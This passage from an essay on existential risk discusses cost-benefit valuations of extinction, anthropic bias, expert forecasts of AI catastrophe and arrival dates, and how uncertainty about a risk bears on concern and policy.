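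In Thorstad's model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is five if the risk is one in six. Eliminating only this century's risk raises the expected number to 1/*r*, or six. The gain is one century whatever the value of *r*. If the risk is one in six and each century has Bostrom's billion people, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth about 60 lives, not 100 million.

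This is a serious objection to the astronomical numbers. The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will later fall. If it fell after this century to one in a million per century, the same tiny cut would be worth about ten million lives. Someone who expects people to master their most dangerous technologies can therefore keep much of Bostrom's conclusion. But they need an argument that such a safe period is coming and will last, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has a good one. It is awkward to claim both that technology keeps creating new dangers and that it will soon stop doing so.

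In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asked whether people can predictably influence the far future at all. Most actions today will have unforeseeable effects in a million years. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent and its effects are easy to foresee, but later events could cancel the benefit of preventing it. Another catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved in humanity's place. Tarsney assumed that such events have a constant chance of happening each year, so the expected effect of an action fades with time. He then compared the result with the value of doing good now.

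He found that the case for working on the far future held up well for someone who simply maximizes expected value. On some plausible assumptions, though, it held up only because of tiny chances of enormous gains, such as a civilization spread over many stars, and not everyone thinks such chances are a sound basis for decisions.

### Putting a price on extinction

Two American authors applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction before the Cambridge proposal. One of them, Richard Posner, a federal judge and law professor, did so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He used the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?* gives as examples smoke detectors and the pay a police officer would give up for a safer beat. If people will pay $7,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand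 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2004. Mises Daily, a hostile critic, treated the figure as absurd in itself, but a better objection is that it is inconsistent with his other figures. In a talk reported by Reason, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for suffering. These figures make the plague worse than the death of everyone on Earth.

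In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007) concluded that Posner had developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly. Posner's discussions of the individual risks nevertheless persuaded Parson that they needed more attention. Posner dismissed the idea that superintelligent machines were a present threat, since they would require decades of scientific advance.

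Jason Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted all future lives when estimating the value of a defence against asteroids. He supposed that spending $20 billion on the defence would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, the defence would save an expected eight billion years of life, at $2.50 each. The cost is this low almost entirely because future lives are counted. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that if everyone now alive died tomorrow, they would lose about 247 billion years of life in total. Counting only those years, Matheny's defence would cost roughly $160,000 for each year saved, which many governments would refuse to pay for a medicine.

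The result is different for AI if the danger is much greater than one in a million. Leigh reports that a 2025 analysis by the economist Charles Jones found a case, under some assumptions, for spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. Under Jones's main assumptions, the figure was above 8 per cent. These results depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how far spending can prevent it, both of which are uncertain. But they show that a purely selfish generation could have reason to spend heavily.

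### What the founders appealed to

The founders' appeal was much closer to Jones's calculation than to Bostrom's. Price's New York Times essay contains no estimate of future lives. It ends by comparing humanity to a vehicle driven through unfamiliar country by a large and badly organized committee, with all the children in the back. Price wrote that "we thrill-seeking grandparents" might have little to lose, but should get the children to buckle up. Most of those children were already alive in 2013, so even someone who gives no weight to merely possible people has reason to care about them.

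The statement's reference to the species could mean more than the deaths of the seven billion people then alive. Rees, a cosmologist, was used to thinking in billions of years, and had written in *Our Final Century* that events on Earth this century might decide whether the distant future contains life. A reader who agrees has a further reason to support the research. But the Cambridge statement doesn't depend on this view, and objections about possible people or the length of the future don't make the seven billion deaths matter less.

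The probability of extinction matters more if only the people alive in 2012 are counted. A one-in-a-billion chance then has an expected loss of seven lives, and hardly anyone would found a research centre to prevent that. If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ lives, the same chance has an expected loss of ten million.

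## Why the probability was hard to estimate

Price and Tallinn gave no probability for an AI catastrophe because they thought nobody knew enough to give one with much confidence. People usually estimate the chance of an accident by counting earlier accidents or by calculating it from a well-tested theory. In 2012 nobody could do either for AI, so estimates relied on personal judgement and varied widely.

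### Risks with a record and risks without one

Asteroids show what a good estimate needs. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on size, which lets them extrapolate to big impacts that nobody has seen. Astronomers have also tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, according to a Cambridge review, ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025). The chance that one this large will hit the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000.

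Humanity's long survival also limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be, including causes nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the odds of it lasting that long would be about one in 500 million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the longer record of the whole genus *Homo* to put the risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh relays a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilization has weaknesses early humans did not have.

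Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence that a new technology is safe. By 2012 humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 67 years. Even if they had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had about an even chance of surviving that long, so its survival rules out only very high risks. AGI did not yet exist, so there was no record of surviving it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, considers counting the deaths that AI has already caused and extending the trend. There are too few deaths to establish a trend. If one did emerge, it would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from existing AI and not from the more advanced AI that people fear.

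### The anthropic shadow

Records of past disasters may also mislead, because nobody survives to study a disaster that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes some natural risks look smaller than they are. They imagined a huge volcanic eruption that has a probability P of happening in some period, and a probability Q that humans survive it if it happens. People looking back can find such an eruption in their past only if their ancestors lived through it. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the chance that they will find one:

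PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In the paper's example, the probability of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the probability that people survive one (Q) is 0.1. Among a thousand planets like the Earth, eruptions would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then be living on 550 planets, of which only 50, about 9 per cent, had an eruption in their past. Anyone who took that record at face value would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record can give no confidence about the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

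Ćirković and colleagues thought the bias affected estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, wherever scientists rely mainly on traces found on Earth. Searching the sky for asteroids largely avoids it. They also criticized a 1983 argument by Rees, one of CSER's founders, and the astrophysicist Piet Hut about whether particle accelerators might trigger a change in empty space that would destroy the Earth. Rees and Hut were reassured because cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues called this partly misleading, since nobody would be here to notice if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

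The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the whole idea is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that people's survival is evidence that deadly disasters are rare, and that this exactly cancels the bias. If there were also a thousand safer planets, each with a 10 per cent chance of an eruption, eruptions would strike 100 of them and people would survive on 10 of those. People who find no eruption in their past could be on any of 500 dangerous planets or 900 safer ones, so the odds that their planet is dangerous are 5 to 9. People who do find an eruption could be on any of 50 dangerous planets or 10 safer ones, so the odds are 5 to 1. If every eruption had been harmless, there would have been 500 and 100 such planets, which is also 5 to 1. The deaths reduce the number of people who can ask the question, but don't change what the survivors should conclude from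 the record.

Thomas's arithmetic is sound if people can treat their own existence as evidence. But in 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written that observers would find themselves in a lucky situation "no matter how frequent" the disasters were. The dispute matters very little for AI, which has no historical record to correct, though it does matter for volcanoes and perhaps for how much comfort to take from the absence of a nuclear war since 1945.

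### A machine that nobody had built

Engineers can estimate the risk of a new bridge collapsing even if no similar bridge has collapsed, because they have a theory of how bridges behave. Nobody had such a theory for AGI, so forecasters had to guess the probability of each step in a chain of events: somebody builds it this century, people lose control of it, and everyone dies as a result. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. If it is exactly one half, and a forecaster can say only that each later step has a probability between 1 and 50 per cent, the chance of extinction is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 8.

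The chain of reasoning behind an estimate might itself be wrong, a problem called model uncertainty. Suppose an analysis puts some risk at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Even physicists, who have excellent theories, produced very different figures for the danger from an American particle collider, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

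The outcome also depended on what people would do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that anyone deciding whether to pay for an asteroid defence needs to know the risk without one. That risk has a clear meaning because asteroids exist whatever people do, whereas AI exists only because people make it. The companies that make it try to keep it controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast of 5 per cent might therefore assume no special precautions, or it might account for everything people will do to prevent a disaster. Someone who expects governments to act in time will give a low figure, but that figure would be a bad reason for governments to do nothing. Probabilities can still be useful here if forecasters say what precautions they assume, although the reader thought them entirely useless. Few of the best-known figures come with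 such an explanation.

### The estimates available in 2012

The founders could have quoted an informal survey from a conference on global catastrophic risks that took place in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
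|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. For AI, the table shows the same probability for at least a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants seem to have thought that a machine able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, whereas they expected survivors after most nuclear wars on that scale.

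Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant zero by a blank, which would make the medians too high. They also warned that people tend to give a higher total when they see a danger broken down into separate causes. They plotted the individual answers without stating how many people had responded. The respondents had all chosen to attend a four-day conference about catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most people. The questions also did not cover the chance that anyone would build superintelligent AI by 2100. A participant who answered 5 per cent might have thought such AI was unlikely but deadly, or likely but mostly safe, and these views call for different kinds of research.

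Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. He conceded that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgement. People who examine the issue are also more likely than others to have already thought it serious.

Between 2012 and 2014 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed 550 people with varying levels of AI expertise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, while those doing ordinary technical research gave about 7 per cent. The figures alone don't show whether the first group had thought harder about the danger or had entered the field because they were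 already worried.

### Forecasts of when AI would arrive

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't give a probability of extinction, because how soon people expect AGI doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Someone can expect it within five years and think it harmless. Researchers can check some arrival forecasts because the predicted dates have already passed, but they can't do this with forecasts of extinction.

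*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature since 1950. It held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The dates were often fifty years apart, even among supposed experts. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 per cent of the predictions labelled as expert and 39 per cent of the rest. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern.

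The paper also tested the suggestion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

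Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and that nobody seemed to be an expert at predicting when AI would arrive. Their comparison contained a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, so several people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

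Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups of forecasters now look quite different, though the data are very sparse. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, as one would expect of people who chose that work. AI Impacts also found that people who made public predictions gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, so collections of published forecasts probably give too much weight to enthusiasts.

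The paper's other reasons for doubt do not depend on the faulty column. Psychologists have found that experts do well at repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting AGI is not a repetitive task, and forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only effort from work that needs a new idea. Managers can roughly predict when a video game will be ready, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough, without showing that it needed no new ideas. The correction does not undermine Armstrong and Sotala's advice to become much less certain about any date for AI.

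### Estimates since 2012

Toby Ord estimates that humanity has a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. Most of that risk comes from AI, to which he gives one in ten. Ord intends his numbers to show only the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is close to the 19 per cent from the 2008 survey, but the agreement is weak evidence because both figures come from the judgement of people in the same small field. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's figures. He concluded in 2025 that the natural risk of extinction is extremely low and that the risks humans create are far more uncertain.

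The most careful attempt at a better estimate was a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who had a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants tried to persuade one another over several months and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

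The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, so they were not underestimating technology in general.

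Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. Accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to how worried forecasters were about extinction. The experts did better on the AI questions, which is some reason to trust them more about how fast AI will advance. But this is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will kill everyone, so the gap between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent remains.

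Surveys of AI researchers have meanwhile grown much larger. In 2024, Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 researchers who had written papers on AI. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. A larger sample gives a clearer picture of average opinion without making the opinions better informed, and the wording would probably have mattered less if respondents had settled estimates.

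The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026, it asked them how much AI would change the United States over the next two decades, and whether it would make people better or worse at skills such as thinking creatively and making hard choices. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025. These answers are not estimates of extinction risk, because a forecaster can expect AI to change a country profoundly without expecting it to kill anyone.

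### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that governments need to justify restrictions on people's freedom, and that nobody can adequately justify these numbers because there are no similar past events and no reliable theory. They call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", though they don't object to forecasting as research or to private organizations using the results. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a high-end AI expert and a low-end superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

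A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve the problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to explain why. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second will greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger, but their scores will differ only on rare events, and only slightly even there. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

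They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People often go into AI because they think it will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. These reasons make exaggeration plausible but don't show how large it is. The essay leaves out possible reasons for underestimation, on the ground that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

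Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their principle about the burden of proof explains why a government might hesitate to restrict AI, but it does not answer his question.

They also wrote that if anyone did use the tournament's figures, the superforecasters' lower ones deserved more trust, because trained forecasters tend to outperform specialists. The later check found the two groups equally accurate overall and the superforecasters clearly worse on AI. Refusing to give numbers is also a problem, because officials still have to decide how much to spend. An official who spends nothing is acting as though the risk were negligible, without having to defend that estimate.

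In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University agrees that a single probability is the wrong tool and proposes two numbers instead. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone going by the visible sides might put the probability of rolling a star at one third. But all we can be sure of is that it is at least one in six, which Lohn calls the degree of belief. It could be as high as four in six, which he calls the plausibility, and the gap between these two numbers shows how much is unknown.

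A forecaster who gives AI extinction a 25 per cent chance might have strong evidence on both sides, weighted one to three, or almost no evidence at all. Lohn's method distinguishes these cases by reporting belief and plausibility separately. With almost no evidence, the forecaster's belief could be as low as 0.1 per cent and their plausibility as high as 99.7 per cent. Experts would still have to judge how strong the evidence is, so the method does not remove the guesswork, but it does show when evidence is lacking. In Lohn's terms, Price and Tallinn were reporting a low degree of belief and a high plausibility, because they had little evidence for or against the claim that AI would destroy humanity.

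## Whether difficulty of assessment is itself a reason for concern

It sounds odd to treat the difficulty of assessing a risk as a reason for concern, since people are ignorant about many harmless things. The founders and their allies usually defended the idea by comparing AI with more familiar dangers, but the comparisons support different conclusions.

Price and Tallinn compared AI risk to a suspicious package, which people leave to a robot even though very few such packages contain bombs. In The Conversation, they added that suspicion would be sensible even if people had good reason to think the risk from AI was very small. The comparison shows that caution is worthwhile when it takes little effort and a mistake could be fatal. But bomb squads examine a package only when something about it, such as where somebody left it, makes it suspicious.

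Bostrom compares AI to a cave that looks empty but may hold a lion. A visitor who cannot see to the back of the cave has no reason to feel safe, and needs no statistics about caves to know this. The cave is a closer analogy for AI than the package is, because the police know roughly how many packages explode. Even so, the visitor's caution depends on knowing that lions exist and might shelter there, since nobody would hesitate for fear of a dragon.

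Tallinn's seat belt analogy concerns a different kind of risk. The odds of a car crash are well known, so a seat belt guards against an unlikely harm, not an unknown one. Price also used the analogy to explain why people neglect precautions. He wrote that many passengers leave the belt off in taxis, perhaps from optimism, because caution isn't cool, or because they don't want to hurt the driver's feelings.

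The founders' sentence can mean at least three things:

- Ignorance is no ground for reassurance. Someone who cannot estimate a danger is not entitled to assume that it is small.
- Ignorance makes the risk itself higher. Once people allow for what they do not know, the probability they should act on goes up.
- Ignorance makes learning valuable, which depends on what research costs and what it can find out.

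### Ignorance is no ground for reassurance

Price's 2013 essay relied on this claim, and he defended it at length in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. He argues that people may ignore a possible disaster only if it is unlikely enough, and that the worse the disaster, the less likely it must be.

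Price supported the rule with a passage by the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one could kill someone. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. He concluded that people who want to dismiss the danger from AI must meet a far higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

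Douglas's examples also show that the right standard depends on what people will do with the answer. A false alarm in an emergency room leads to a few hours of waiting and some tests, whereas a false conviction may take away years of someone's freedom. A false alarm about AI would do little harm if it led to a research centre, but much more if it led governments to ban a useful technology. Price can therefore be right that sceptics carry the burden of proof on whether to study the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor are right that advocates of restrictions carry it on whether to limit people's freedom.

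Price also proposed the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI killing the whole species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction would still mean an expected loss of 800 lives.

Nobody in 2012 could show that the risk from AI was anywhere near that low, so on this reading the founders were right. But the claim is modest, because someone who has no idea whether a risk is one in ten or one in ten million has no grounds for assuming either safety or disaster.

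### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A stronger argument came from three researchers at FHI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

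Here X is the disaster, and P(X | sound) is the probability of disaster given that the argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both one in 1,000, the first term is just under 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The second term is a thousand times the figure in the report.

An error rate of one in 1,000 is a generous assumption about scientists. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if readers examined them all as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

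A calculation can be wrong because of a mistake in the arithmetic, in the model of the situation, or in the general theory the model uses. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

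Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Before RHIC, an American collider, opened, physicists considered whether it could make strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. They used the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars to calculate a risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

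RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom identified what they considered a real flaw in the argument for its safety. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. This example is weaker than it seems, because their corrected limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year, was lower than the original. And if Thomas is right that survivors may count their own survival as evidence, there may have been no flaw.

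Ord and colleagues asked how unlikely a disaster at the newer and more powerful Large Hadron Collider would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives out of the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If one safety argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for such a low figure and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

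They had no basis for a higher figure either. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger, and most of the ways physicists could be wrong would leave the Earth intact. A 2008 analysis by Giddings and Mangano shows how scientists can reduce the remaining doubt. It gives three arguments, all of which would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. First, they argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. Second, black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, because the process that removes it also makes them evaporate. Third, if they lost their charge without evaporating, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

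Mangano nevertheless overstated the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he told an audience at FHI that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that he was wrong, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster if he was, the risk would be 10⁻²⁴, or ten thousand trillion times his figure. Even that risk would be far too small to worry about, despite the enormous increase.

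In 2012, no careful analysis had produced a low estimate of the risk from AI, as one had for the colliders, so the formula had nothing to correct. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for error hardly changes an estimate of about 10 per cent and lowers an extremely high one. The founders therefore could not use the formula to show that the risk from AI was high.

The difficulty of assessing the risk could count against someone who was confident that it was negligible. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but admits a 5 per cent chance of having misunderstood the subject, in which case the risk would be 1 per cent. The sceptic should then act on a risk of about one in 2,000. To keep close to the original figure, they would have to be almost certain of their reasoning about a machine that nobody had built. The members of the AAAI panel were sceptical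 in 2009 but did not publish their reasons, so outsiders could not judge how likely they were to be mistaken.

### Doubt about orders of magnitude

An obvious objection is that an uncertain risk may turn out to be lower than people think as well as higher. Whether the two possibilities cancel out depends on what people are unsure about. The table assumes seven billion people and shows how four states of belief affect the expected loss:

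| What someone believes about the risk | Probability to act on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 10% | 10% | 700 million lives |
| It is anywhere from 0 to 20%, all equally likely | 10% | 700 million lives |
| It is 10% or 0.001%, equally likely | About 5% | 350 million lives |
| It is probably 0.001%, with one chance in 100 that it is 10% | About 0.1% | 7 million lives |

The first two rows have the same expected deaths. Being unsure where the risk lies between 0 and 20 per cent is no worse than knowing that it is 10 per cent, because the high and low possibilities balance. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, but the dislike does not add expected deaths. If all doubt were of this kind, the difficulty of assessing a risk would not increase it.

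The third row is different because its two possibilities differ by a factor of 10,000. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 0.1 per cent, but using that as a middle estimate would understate the risk by a factor of 50. The average is about half the larger figure, because the smaller one is close to zero.

NASA had a disagreement of this kind before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. As Price recounts, the agency's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned estimated it at about one in 100. An outsider who trusted both groups equally should have acted on a risk of about one in 200. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights killed their crews, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

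In 2012 people who had thought about AI disagreed as widely as NASA's managers and engineers, and this is the best argument that ignorance made the risk higher. But it raises the probability only above a low or middling estimate that someone might otherwise have used. The result also depends on how much credence someone gives the high figure. In the last row of the table, half credence gives 5 per cent and one chance in 100 gives 0.1 per cent. Ignorance of the risk is no reason to choose one credence over the other, so people still need some evidence that the high figure is credible.

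### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that ignorance about the worst outcomes of climate change can matter more than everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called the supporting result the dismal theorem.

The theorem starts from the difficulty of learning about rare events from limited experience. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. If people know its average and spread exactly, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate both from five observations, the chance that the next result will be at least five estimated standard deviations above the estimated average is about one in 200. The curve is the same in both cases, but their estimate of its spread may be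 much too small. Statisticians call such a forecast fat-tailed because the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get more extreme.

A fat tail is dangerous if harm grows as fast as probability shrinks. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance of losing 10 units, a one in 100 chance of losing 100, a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected loss, so the total never stops growing. If the chances for the same losses were one in 10, one in 1,000, one in 100,000, and so on, the total would settle at about 1.1 units. Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions, climate change is like the first case. The expected loss then has no limit, so society should apparently pay everything it has to avoid the danger.

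Weitzman did not think this was literally true. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he wrote that nobody would give up all output to prevent a climate disaster. An economist can always get a finite answer by ignoring outcomes beyond a certain point, but the answer then depends mostly on where that point is. In the example above, stopping after three possibilities gives an expected loss of 3, and stopping after thirty gives 30. Weitzman wanted economists to admit to politicians that their answers depend on this choice.

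William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose models Weitzman was criticizing, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only in special conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. In a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he explained that the tail has to be very fat and the harm must have no upper limit. The second condition leads to strange results. If total ruin is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its arriving is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

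Nordhaus also tested whether the tail is fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. He collected the largest falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, most of them caused by wars, revolutions or turmoil in commodity prices. Falls of more than half were not very rare, but bigger ones became rare quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people are much more averse to risk than economists usually find. Although useful for studying bad decades, these data are poor evidence about the end of civilization, because every country in them could trade with others or receive their help. Nordhaus found no "loaded gun" but still thought that economists should pay careful attention to extreme events such as earthquakes, financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

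Anyone who counts only people alive today can ignore the infinities, because the expected loss is then at most seven billion lives multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe. But Weitzman's more modest point still applies to AI. The expected loss depends heavily on the probability of the worst outcome, which we have the least experience to judge, so a precise calculation would give false confidence.

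Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about whether people can wait and see. If mistakes are easy to reverse, ignorance matters much less, because people can act when they learn that things are going badly. Weitzman doubted this would work for the climate, since about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air after 1,000 years. For AI, the answer depends on how suddenly it becomes dangerous. An intelligence explosion might leave no time to correct a mistake, whereas gradual progress would give people warnings and a chance to respond.

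### Alarm at every imaginable disaster

Tallinn argued in his Cambridge lecture that a probability of disaster above zero was enough to justify concern. This invites the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If a failure to rule out disaster is a cause for concern, it seems that people should worry about pencils.

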